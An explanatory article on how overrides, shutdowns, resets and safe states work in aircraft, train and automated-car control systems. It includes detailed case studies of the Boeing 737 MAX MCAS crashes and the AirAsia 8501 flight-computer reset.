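# Override, shutdown and reset of safety-critical automation in cars, trains and aircraft

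## Override, shutdown, reset and safe states

Safety-critical automation controls all or part of a vehicle and can kill people if it acts wrongly. Examples include aircraft autopilots, the signalling computers that enforce train speed limits, and the software that controls driverless taxis. Engineers design this equipment so that a person or a higher-ranking system can override it, it can shut down, and someone can reset it. These interruptions are meant to protect people, but they have also caused accidents, because the vehicle's weight and location can still make it dangerous afterwards, and its computers may have lost information they held a minute earlier.

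### Three ways to interrupt a machine

An override is a command from a person, or from a system of higher priority, that displaces what the automation is doing. It differs from disengagement, which switches the automation off. The most careful distinction between the two comes from aviation. *AC 25.1329-1C*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular on acceptable autopilot designs, defines a crew override as acting to "prevent, oppose, or alter" a function's operation without first disengaging it. A pilot who pulls hard on the control column while the autopilot is flying has overridden the autopilot, which may well still be on.

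When a pilot applies force to the controls against the autopilot, the result depends on the design. Some autopilots disengage when the force is large enough. On some aircraft types, 25 pounds at the column counts as a deliberate pull, except during an approach. Bumping the column while climbing into the seat should not disengage the autopilot. Other autopilots stay engaged however hard the pilot pulls. In both designs, the pilot and the autopilot work against each other for a time, which doesn't happen with a plain off switch. The circular gives the example of automatic trim, which adjusts the aircraft's balance to relieve a steady force on the controls. If a pilot presses gently for a long time, the trim may run the opposite way, and the aircraft then lurches when the autopilot disengages. This is why US federal regulations (eCFR) state that an autopilot "may not create a potential hazard"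 when the crew applies an override force.

Shutdown means that the automation stops performing its function, on command or by its own decision, whether or not the vehicle stops. When an autopilot shuts down, nobody is steering the aircraft until a pilot takes the controls, so the same US rules require a visible and an audible warning at that moment. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for automated cars, a system that needs no human backup disengages only after the car has reached a stable stop or a person is already driving. It may delay a passenger's request to switch it off, because switching off immediately could leave the car travelling at motorway speed with neither a person nor the automation driving.

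A reset restarts a computer or function from a defined initial state. It erases anything the designers did not store permanently or arrange to reload. Because a reset clears only what was in memory, it does not fix a cracked solder joint or a wrong line of code, and the fault may return later. People confuse resetting with repairing because a restarted machine often works. The reset may also erase information the vehicle needs, and there may be no error message because the initial state is itself valid.

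### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which a failed system poses an acceptable risk. For a train, this usually means standing still while the signalling keeps other trains away. In a fail-safe design, a fault puts the system into its safe state, usually by stopping it. The railway air brake is the classic example. Pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes released, so a break in the pipe applies them without anyone having to act. The EU's consolidated technical specification for rolling stock (EUR-Lex, 2025) applies the same principle to doors, which must stay locked if their controls lose power. An interlock must also withhold traction until every door is closed and locked.

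An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so its essential systems have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep functioning after a fault. That requires redundancy, which the FAA's 2024 circular on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines as more than one independent means of doing a job. Comparing the outputs of two computers can reveal a disagreement but not which computer is wrong, so the sensible response is to shut both down, which suits a train because it can stop safely. With a third computer, two can outvote one and the function continues.

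Aviation regulators use "fail-safe" for their whole approach to safe design, which is confusing. In the 1988 version of the FAA's circular, *AC 25.1309-1A*, the fail-safe concept "considers the effects of failures and combinations of failures" in defining a safe design, and does not involve stopping.

Redundant systems must by definition be independent, which is hard to ensure. Duplicate equipment can easily hide a single point of failure, which is one fault that defeats both a function and its safeguard. For example, two computers on the same power supply both fail if it does. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent of each other. It also singles out latent failures, which no one detects when they happen. If a backup fails this way, the crew keeps flying without knowing that the redundancy is gone.

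Cars fall between trains and aircraft, because a car can stop within seconds but may be somewhere unsafe to stop, such as the fast lane or a level crossing. The vocabulary for this comes from SAE International. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is active. Fallback is what the system or a person does when the automation can no longer continue. The minimal risk condition, called the "mitigated risk condition" in the 2026 United Nations driving rules, is the stable, stopped condition that the vehicle tries to reach as fallback. The definition is loose enough to cover a stop in the current lane, a manoeuvre out of traffic and even a drive back to the depot, so a car parked on the shoulder and a car stationary in a live lane at night can both satisfy it.

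Before that stop, the car may run in a degraded mode, meaning that it operates without some automatic functions or protections, for example at reduced speed or on backup power. If the failure has disabled the ADS altogether, a vehicle function separate from the ADS brings the car to a controlled stop along its path. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy.

### A burning train in a tunnel

Standing still is no longer a safe state for a train that is on fire underground. The detailed European rules for this case are split between the rolling stock specification and the tunnel safety specification, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014).

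Suppose a passenger sees smoke and pulls the alarm while the train is going through a long tunnel at 80 km/h. A light and a sound alert the driver, who has 10 seconds, give or take one, to acknowledge the alarm. The train covers about 220 metres in that time. If the driver acknowledges the alarm, the train keeps going, a signal at the handle shows the passenger that someone has noticed, and the driver or other staff aboard can speak to the people there. If the driver does not respond, the train starts to brake automatically. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the driver may override this braking at any time.

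At a platform, a passenger alarm brakes the train at once, and the driver can cancel the braking only after a complete stop. This rule applies from standstill until the train has partly left the platform, because the main danger then is someone caught in a door, and help is a few metres away. In a tunnel, the same handle alerts the driver and stops the train only if the driver doesn't answer. UNI, the Italian standards body, lists both purposes in its summary of the European passenger alarm standard: to stop the train automatically at platforms, and elsewhere to let the driver keep it moving or choose a safe place to stop.

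If a train stopped in a tunnel during a fire, passengers would have to climb down into smoke, onto a walkway that may be only 80 centimetres wide. The European Commission's operating rule for an incident inside a tunnel is therefore to drive the train out or to the next evacuation and rescue point, a marked stopping place with a water supply for firefighters and a way to a safe area.

That rule is useless if the fire disables the train first, and so the rolling stock specification sets a minimum running capability. Category A trains, which serve lines where tunnels or the gaps between rescue points do not exceed 5 km, must keep their brakes working for 4 minutes of fire. Category B trains may use tunnels of any length. They must keep both brakes and traction working for 15 minutes at no less than 80 km/h. The figure matches the distance, since for these trains the rescue points may lie up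 to 20 km apart:

20 km ÷ 80 km/h = 0.25 h = 15 minutes

The tunnel rules of Bane NOR, which manages Norway's railway infrastructure, assume that a train with a fire aboard can drive out of a 20 km tunnel, protected by fire barriers that last at least 15 minutes. If the fire starts just after the train passes a rescue point and the train can travel at only 60 km/h, it needs 20 minutes to reach the next one, 5 minutes longer than the barriers' required minimum.

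During a fire, a train designed to fail safe must instead be fail-operational for a quarter of an hour. Its brakes must work, which includes not applying without being commanded. If a pipe in a fail-safe air brake burned through, the train would stop in exactly the place the operating rule tells the driver to leave. A door that will not lock raises the same problem because the interlock would withhold traction, so the specification gives the driver a manual override of the interlock for exceptional situations.

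The driver's power to keep the train moving also depends on the state of the alarm system. Once the driver has acknowledged one alarm, the system acknowledges all later ones automatically until the crew has reset every handle, so a second handle pulled in another coach starts no new countdown. ("Reset" here means putting the handle's alarm back to rest, not restarting a computer.) If staff have isolated the alarm system, or it has broken down, the train counts as being in degraded mode and pulling a handle must apply the brakes directly. Direct braking is fail-safe in the open air but is the wrong response in a tunnel fire.

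A stopped train can become dangerous even when there is no fire. The European Commission does not consider an unplanned halt of more than 10 minutes a threat in itself, but passengers may let themselves out onto the track, and operators must have rules to prevent this.

These specifications do not apply to metros. A driverless metro has nobody in a cab to judge an alarm, so its designers have to decide in advance how the train will respond. Usually a train still at the platform stays there, while a train between stations runs on to the next one and waits with its doors open. This works because metro stations are close together, often a minute or two apart. The alarm handle also connects the passenger to control room staff, who can keep other trains back. These staff can override the programmed response, but they are not on the train and rely on a radio link.

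### Levels of automation

SAE International classifies driving automation by how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system. At Level 0 the person does all of the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. Systems at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system drives by itself but relies on a person to take over when it issues a takeover request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene". It keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system performs the fallback itself but drives only within limits, such as a mapped city district or fair weather. Level 5 has no such limits.

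Driverless cars at Level 4 often depend on remote assistance, in which remote staff give the vehicle guidance without steering it. In SAE's example, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. If the assistant steered or braked the car in real time, that would be remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation.

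Railways use grades of automation instead. In grade 1, a driver operates the train, and automatic protection brakes it if it goes too fast. In grade 2, a computer drives between stations, while a driver in the cab handles departures and problems. Grade 3 has an attendant aboard but no driver in the cab, and grade 4 needs no staff on the train.

### How an override path works

Designers must decide in advance which commands take priority in an override. On a train, a demand for emergency braking overrides a demand for power. The ranking can change with the vehicle's position, as the passenger alarm shows. Designers must also decide what happens when the override ends. The displaced function might stay off or resume as soon as the person lets go, and a pilot who expects one and gets the other is in danger. The FAA asks applicants to consider what happens when a crew holds an override force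 for some time and then abruptly releases it.

The command that takes priority must also get through without depending on the equipment it is meant to overrule. A stop button that only sends a message to the malfunctioning computer is a single point of failure. A train's emergency brake control therefore typically vents the brake pipe or breaks an electrical circuit directly. In an airliner, each pilot can disengage the autopilot by pressing a button on the control wheel with a finger or thumb while keeping the other hand on the thrust levers. If the safety assessment shows that another way to disengage is needed, designers have to consider whether it is independent of that button, whether each pilot can reach it, and whether it could fail unnoticed. The FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker for this purpose.

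Some overrides are automatic because people are sometimes too slow or unconscious. European trains have a monitor that sounds a warning and then brakes the train if the driver touches none of the recognised controls for a set time, which the workshop can adjust between 5 and 60 seconds. The monitor also reacts when the same action continues for too long, because a collapsed driver's weight could hold a control down. If the full service brake does not take effect, the emergency brake engages.

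The same arrangement can guard an automatic controller that is too complicated to verify, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by an engineer. Engineers call it a simplex architecture or runtime assurance. The complex controller does the ordinary driving. An independent monitor compares the vehicle's state with a fixed limit and, when the vehicle reaches it, hands control to a simple backup controller that can do little more than brake. The safety proof then depends entirely on the monitor, the switch and the backup. The complex controller may make errors that nobody foresaw, as long as the monitor can detect their consequences in time.

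"In time" has an exact meaning here. The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. A vehicle at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes bite and a deceleration *a*, needs a distance

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

to stop. For a train at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), with a delay of one second and a deceleration of one metre per second squared, that comes to 22 + 247 = 269 metres. A monitor that waits until the obstacle is 200 metres away has waited too long, however reliable its electronics.

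A monitor that shares a sensor with the controller may miss the same obstacle, and any monitor guards only against the hazards its designers specified. If it intervenes too readily, it creates new hazards, such as a car braking hard for no reason in front of a lorry, and engineers then come under pressure to make it intervene less. Above all, a monitor needs a safe backup action, which is much easier to find for a train on open track than for an aircraft, because the aircraft's backup has to keep it flying.

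### Certification

In certification, a manufacturer shows that a design meets the safety rules, and a regulator or another authorised body accepts that it does. For airliners, the core of certification is the system safety assessment. In its final rule of August 2024, the FAA describes this as a structured process for identifying the risks in aircraft systems and showing that the systems meet their requirements (Federal Register, 2024). Engineers list what could go wrong, class each failure condition by its effect, and show that the worse its effect, the rarer it is.

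| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some extra work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins, discomfort or injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹), and never from a single failure |

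The last figure comes from rough arithmetic. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators assumed that an airliner has around a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided by a hundred, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition.

No test can confirm such a number directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA introduced the probabilities in 1982, as aircraft took on more safety-critical functions, and still intends them to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. The probabilities also don't account for design mistakes. The agency distinguishes a failure, in which a part no longer works as intended, from an error, such as a wrong requirement. It addresses errors through development assurance, which is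 planned and systematic work to find and correct them.

Railways give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how rarely it may fail dangerously. SIL 4 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and each step down allows ten times as many. Because software does not wear out at a measurable rate, the rail software standards list development methods for each level. The EU rolling stock specification also grades by the harm a failure could credibly cause. For several doors opening while the train is running, the text on EUR-Lex lists a possible "fatality" on trains where nobody is supposed to stand near the doors, and "fatalities" on trains where some passengers do.

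The main functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. The rigour it requires depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. If no driver is aboard, the assessment cannot rely on one to avoid it. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a working camera system misidentifies a white lorry as sky.

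European authorities approve a type of vehicle before its sale, while American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting the federal standards. For automated driving, developers increasingly add a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for a robotaxi in dry weather on mapped streets does not show that the same car is safe in snow.

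## The 737 MAX, where the pilot's correction restarted the automatic trim

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people in total. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit the ground near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, false readings from one sensor set off an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down. The pilots could override MCAS with a thumb switch, but using the switch also reset it, and five seconds after they let go, MCAS could push the nose down again.

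### Trim and the purpose of MCAS

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail. The pilot pushes or pulls the control column to move the elevator, a hinged surface along the stabiliser's rear edge. On a 737 the whole stabiliser also pivots. An electric motor usually drives this adjustment, which is called trim. In a well-trimmed aircraft the pilot can hold level flight with almost no force on the column. If the stabiliser is set too far nose-down, the pilot has to keep pulling, and if it is far enough nose-down, even a hard pull cannot hold the nose up.

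The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated for a side effect of the 737 MAX's new engines. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2020) explains that they are larger than the previous 737's engines and sit higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS restored the required feel by trimming the nose down as the pilot pulled. It worked only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610, adds that Boeing also had a commercial reason for MCAS. It wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

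### How the thumb switch restarted MCAS

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor read too high, the original software produced this sequence:

1. MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed it could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
2. The pilot felt the column grow heavy, pulled back, and pressed the thumb switch to trim the nose up again. The switch took priority over MCAS.
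3. The pilot released the switch, and MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later the sensor still read high, so MCAS commanded another full nose-down movement.

If the angle of attack had really been high, lowering the nose would have reduced it, and MCAS would have returned the stabiliser to its starting position. But a miscalibrated sensor kept reading high whatever the aircraft did. Like the computer resets described earlier, the reset triggered by the pilot's trim switch erased important information, in this case how far MCAS had already moved the stabiliser. Each new command moved the stabiliser a further fixed amount from its current position. KNKT traced this to an assumption that pilots would always hold the switch long enough to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim.

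Suppose instead that the pilot recovers only a fraction *r* of each movement *m*. Just after the *n*th activation, the stabiliser is out of position by

*M* = *m* × [1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)]

If *r* is 1, the error never exceeds one movement, however often MCAS acts. If the pilot recovers 60 per cent of each 2.5-degree movement, the error would peak at 2.5 degrees, then 3.5, then 4.5. KNKT gives the physical limit of nose-down travel as 4.2 degrees, so the third activation drives the stabiliser to its stop.

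The pilot's thumb switch also moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. Lion Air's flight data show the switch moving it about 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up, so the pilot had to hold the switch for about twelve seconds to undo a full nine-second activation. At these rates, the stabiliser in the 60 per cent example reaches its stop in under a minute. At high speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser by as little as 0.65 degrees at a time, so the error would take more cycles to build up.

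The elevator can no longer adequately counter the stabiliser even before the stabiliser reaches its stop. US and Indonesian rules let an aircraft require at most 75 pounds (34 kg) of force for a short two-handed pull on the column. When investigators let MCAS activate twice in Boeing's simulator without trimming back, one participant called the column "too heavy".

### The overrides available to the crews

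Pulling the column was the most natural response, and on earlier 737s it also stopped the trim. A switch connected to the column cut off any electric trim that opposed the pilot's pull. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active. The pilot could still raise the elevator, but the stabiliser kept moving.

The thumb switch stopped and reversed the stabiliser but also reset MCAS. Two cutout switches behind the thrust levers stopped MCAS completely by cutting power to the trim motor. They also disabled the thumb switches, so the crew had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel. On the previous generation of 737, one of the two cutout switches cut off only the automatic trim, so pilots could isolate the automation and keep their electric trim.

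Boeing and the FAA had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. Only the runaway stabiliser procedure called for the cutout switches, and pilots knew a runaway as trim that runs continuously. MCAS stopped trimming when they pressed the thumb switch and didn't start again for five seconds, so it didn't look like a runaway.

According to KNKT, the crew could break the cycle by using the cutout switches, holding the thumb switch long enough to trim the aircraft fully, or no longer using the thumb switch at all. The last option would have worked because MCAS would not activate again without a reset, but no pilot could have been expected to think of it without knowing how MCAS worked. Extending the flaps also disabled MCAS. The Lion Air 610 crew kept the flaps extended for nearly two minutes, then retracted them, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of why.

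### The crew that coped

The same Lion Air aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the night before with the same fault. Its left angle-of-attack sensor, which an engineer had just replaced, read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft lifted off and did not stop. The crew then received warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

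This crew had some advantages. An engineer had told them about the replaced sensor. The captain soon handed control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and found that his own were wrong. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. He later turned it back on, saw the nose-down trim return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

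Even so, they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to reach the cutout switches. MCAS activated 12 times in that period, and they kept control by repeatedly trimming back.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded from this earlier flight that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could diagnose and handle the problem using existing procedures. The flight was weak evidence for this, because it involved only one crew, who had a third pilot to help. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure, and the MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on the software.

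### Lion Air 610

The next morning's crew had the same warnings but no third pilot. After the flaps came up for the second time, MCAS acted more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered it with the thumb switch, usually for several seconds at a time, and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet, but he never used the cutout switches.

About a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take over but did not mention how much trimming he had been doing. KNKT's flight data show that the captain had kept control by holding the trim indicator above 5. Each unit is about one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

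| Seconds after the first activation under the first officer | MCAS trims nose-down for | First officer trims nose-up for | Indicator after MCAS acts | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | not given |
| 15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 53 | until the recording ends | none | not given | not given |

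In the first four rows, MCAS trimmed nose-down for a total of 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. The pull on the control column reached 103 pounds (47 kg), above the 75-pound limit, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the sequence, based on Ethiopia's preliminary findings. Shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of that movement. Five seconds after he released the trim switch, MCAS acted again. He reversed all of the second movement, but part of the first remained when the crew cut off power to the electric trim.

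The cutout switches therefore stopped MCAS with the stabiliser in a bad position, and disabled the quickest means of correcting it. The pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. They tried to trim by hand, but it did not work. Air pressing on a badly trimmed stabiliser makes the hand wheel hard to turn, and the pressure rises with speed. The FAA later had Boeing test the wheel forces and accepted them up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. Flight 302 had exceeded that speed, with its engines still near take-off power.

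The recorder shows two brief nose-up movements from the thumb switches about 32 seconds before impact, which means the power was back on. The movements were too short to restore the trim. Five seconds later MCAS acted for the last time, and the nose dropped.

The cutout procedure helped only if the crew did the steps in the right order. If they had first trimmed the aircraft fully with the thumb switch and then cut off the power within five seconds, the aircraft would have been stable and MCAS disabled.

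### The three-second assumption

Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the class below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It based this on four assumptions, all consistent with FAA guidance: that pilots would easily recognise the movement and could counter it with the column, that this would take no exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately trim away any heavy force, and that they would follow memorised procedures if necessary. Boeing used the FAA's figure of three seconds for the pilots' response time. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) summed up the Indonesian objection that Boeing expected a correct response within three seconds from crews who didn't know that the system existed.

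MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, which a pilot can counter with the column. By one measure the Lion Air 610 captain reacted in time, since he pulled the column less than two seconds after the first activation began. But he did not use the thumb switch until MCAS had finished, about ten seconds after it started. Pilots reacted quickly to the force they felt, but not in the way the safety assessment required.

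During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim out each movement. This is equivalent to assuming *r* = 1 in the formula above.

The assessment had also begun with a weaker MCAS, which could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees, reviewed the hazard and left its classification unchanged. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing ever tested the full low-speed movement in the simulator. According to the report, Boeing did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the higher limit.

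Because the hazard was classified as only "major", Boeing did not have to trace how individual failures could cause it, and one sensor was acceptable. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had accumulated about a million sensor-hours with one failure, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. That meets the requirement for a major failure (10⁻⁵) but is ten times too high for a hazardous one (10⁻⁷). A rate based on one failure is uncertain, and KNKT notes that the same sensor has failed less often on other aircraft. KNKT's main argument, which does not depend on this estimate, is that a hazardous classification would normally have led Boeing to use two sensors.

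The NTSB's main criticism was that Boeing had tested the hazard without the cockpit warnings that would accompany it. Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator and watched pilots respond, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no conflicting instruments. On the real flights, those warnings came first and suggested a different problem. The Lion Air first officer spent the flight on the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which requires the aircraft to be trimmed and stable before pilots compare instruments. The aircraft was never in that state while MCAS was active.

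In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing’s 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) presented the agency's seven recommendations to the US Senate. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for every alert a pilot might face during a failure, on the MAX and all other airliners. It also asked for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilot response, and for cockpit systems that show pilots what to deal with first.

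The Joint Authorities Technical Review, to which the FAA had invited nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. It also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The second finding goes beyond the NTSB's complaint, because better assumptions about pilots would not have helped a regulator that didn't know what the pilots would be responding to.

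### Crew and maintenance errors

Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. KNKT, the investigating agency, counted nine contributing factors. Its chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said that avoiding any one of them might have prevented the crash, according to Antara News' *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*.

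The sensor was most likely miscalibrated when it left a Florida repair shop. The installation test in Denpasar should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the results, and the photographs he later supplied as proof showed a different aircraft. The captain of the flight to Jakarta then reported the conflicting instruments but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches, so the maintenance staff treated the wrong problem. A cockpit message that the two sensors disagreed would have pointed them to the right problem, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs and that, according to the investigators, Lion Air should have grounded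 the jet after the earlier faults.

On flight 610, the first officer could not recall the steps he was supposed to have memorised for unreliable airspeed, and he took more than three minutes to find the checklist. Difficulty with aircraft handling was already noted in his training records. The crew never declared an emergency, and air traffic control kept giving them new headings.

Investigators disagreed more sharply about the Ethiopian crew. In their final report, in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators concluded that MCAS had made the aircraft unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of Boeing, because a skilled crew may be able to recover from a failure that many ordinary crews would not survive, and certification has to allow for ordinary crews.

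### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared its return in November 2020. Boeing said its software changes would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever recurring. They changed each part of the cycle:

- MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts once per high-angle event. The thumb switch can pause it but no longer resets it, and the total movement cannot exceed one command. Only a return to a low angle of attack makes MCAS ready to act again.
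- It stops trimming at a position that leaves the pilot enough elevator to control the aircraft with the column alone.
- A monitor working across the two flight control computers detects erroneous stabiliser commands and shuts them down, whether or not MCAS produced them.

The aircraft can do without MCAS when the sensors disagree, because it needs the function only in unusual manoeuvres, and the FAA found in tests that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour was acceptable without it. The crew sees a message that speed trim has failed and has nothing further to do. But shutting down or resetting a computer with wider duties can remove protections the crew depends on, as happened on AirAsia 8501.

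The monitor came from a wider search for faults, in which Boeing and the FAA found that an extremely unlikely computer failure, such as a fault in a single chip, could move the stabiliser and require a prompt response from the pilots. Earlier practice would have relied on that response. The FAA now required that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement message work on every MAX, and the FAA required special pilot training, including on MCAS.

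### Pilot response in later law and guidance

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers seeking approval for a new or amended airliner design to use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. Manufacturers must support those assumptions with test data, analysis or another technical method, but the act does not set a specific response time to replace the three-second assumption.

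It also required modern crew-alerting systems on airliners certified after December 2022. Congress then exempted the remaining MAX versions, which share the older cockpit. In return, it required an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

The FAA's 2024 circular on system safety applies the same principle to any assessment that relies on the crew. Under the circular, the manufacturer should verify that pilots will recognise the indication and can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time.

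## AirAsia 8501, where a flight computer was reset in the air

Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore, crashed into the Karimata Strait on 28 December 2014, killing all 162 people aboard. A solder joint had cracked in a device that limits how far the rudder can move, but this fault did not endanger the flight. To stop the repeated warnings it triggered, the crew apparently cut the power to two flight computers, which disconnected the autopilot and removed several automatic protections. This reset seems to have been deliberate, whereas the 737 MAX pilots had reset MCAS without knowing it.

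### The computers and the control laws

On the A320, pilots steer with small sidesticks, and computers turn the sticks' signals into movements of the control surfaces. The aircraft has seven flight control computers, according to KNKT's 2015 final report on the accident. Two of them, the Flight Augmentation Computers (FACs), control the rudder electrically. They damp side-to-side swings, coordinate turns, adjust the rudder trim, and restrict rudder travel at high speed, when a large movement could overload the structure. Their other functions include calculating the speed limits on the pilots' displays and detecting wind shear. FAC 1 normally controls the rudder, and FAC 2 takes over any function that fails.

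A control law is the set of rules the computers use to respond to the sticks. In normal law, the computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside set limits. If both FACs fail, the aircraft switches to alternate law, which removes most of those limits. The last column of this table gives the highest values recorded on flight 8501, all in alternate law.

| | Normal law | Alternate law | Flight 8501 |
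|---|---|---|---|
| Nose-up pitch | At most 30° | No limit | 45° |
| Bank | At most 67° | No limit | 104° |
| Angle of attack | Held below a set maximum, even with the stick fully back | A gentle nose-down signal and a stall warning | 48° |

Alternate law still limits the forces that a manoeuvre puts on the airframe. After further failures the aircraft can drop to direct law, in which the elevator directly follows the stick and the pilot has to trim by hand.

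### Four warnings in fifteen minutes

The aircraft was cruising at 32,000 feet with the first officer flying and the captain handling any faults. Shortly after 6 am local time, both channels of the rudder travel limiter failed. A chime sounded and the warning display showed the procedure for switching each FAC off and on again, one at a time, with its push-button on the overhead panel. The captain did this and the limiter worked again. It failed a second time about eight minutes later, a third time four minutes after that, and a fourth time two minutes later. The crew cleared the second and third failures with the same push-button procedure.

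The pilots could have left the fault alone. When both channels fail, the rudder limit stays at its last value, and the autopilot and the other FAC functions keep working. KNKT concluded that the failure did not affect the safe continuation of the flight.

Investigators later found cracked solder on the circuit boards of both channels. The joints had been fatigued by repeated heating and cooling as the unit switched on and off and the aircraft climbed and descended. The two channels were meant to back each other up, but the same process had damaged both. The cracks broke the circuit only intermittently, so the limiter could fail and then work normally a minute later, which made it seem that a reset had fixed it.

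### The evidence for the circuit breakers

The flight recorder shows no push-button reset after the fourth warning. Instead, FAC 1 lost electrical power 54 seconds after the warning. Its power returned after roughly ten seconds, and FAC 2 lost power 17 seconds after FAC 1 had. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the aircraft dropped to alternate law.

KNKT inferred that someone had cut power to the computers by pulling their circuit breakers and had then pushed the breakers back in. The recorded signals fluctuated in the same pattern as three days earlier, when an engineer had pulled the same breakers on the ground. A breaker can pop out by itself after a short circuit, but someone has to push it back in. Investigators also reproduced the warning messages by pulling the breakers in a simulator.

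The evidence for the breaker reset is good but circumstantial. The cockpit conversation before the power loss was unintelligible. SBS's *Faulty part, crew response 'factors' in AirAsia crash* reports that investigators cautioned there was no proof of the reset, and KNKT called it only "likely".

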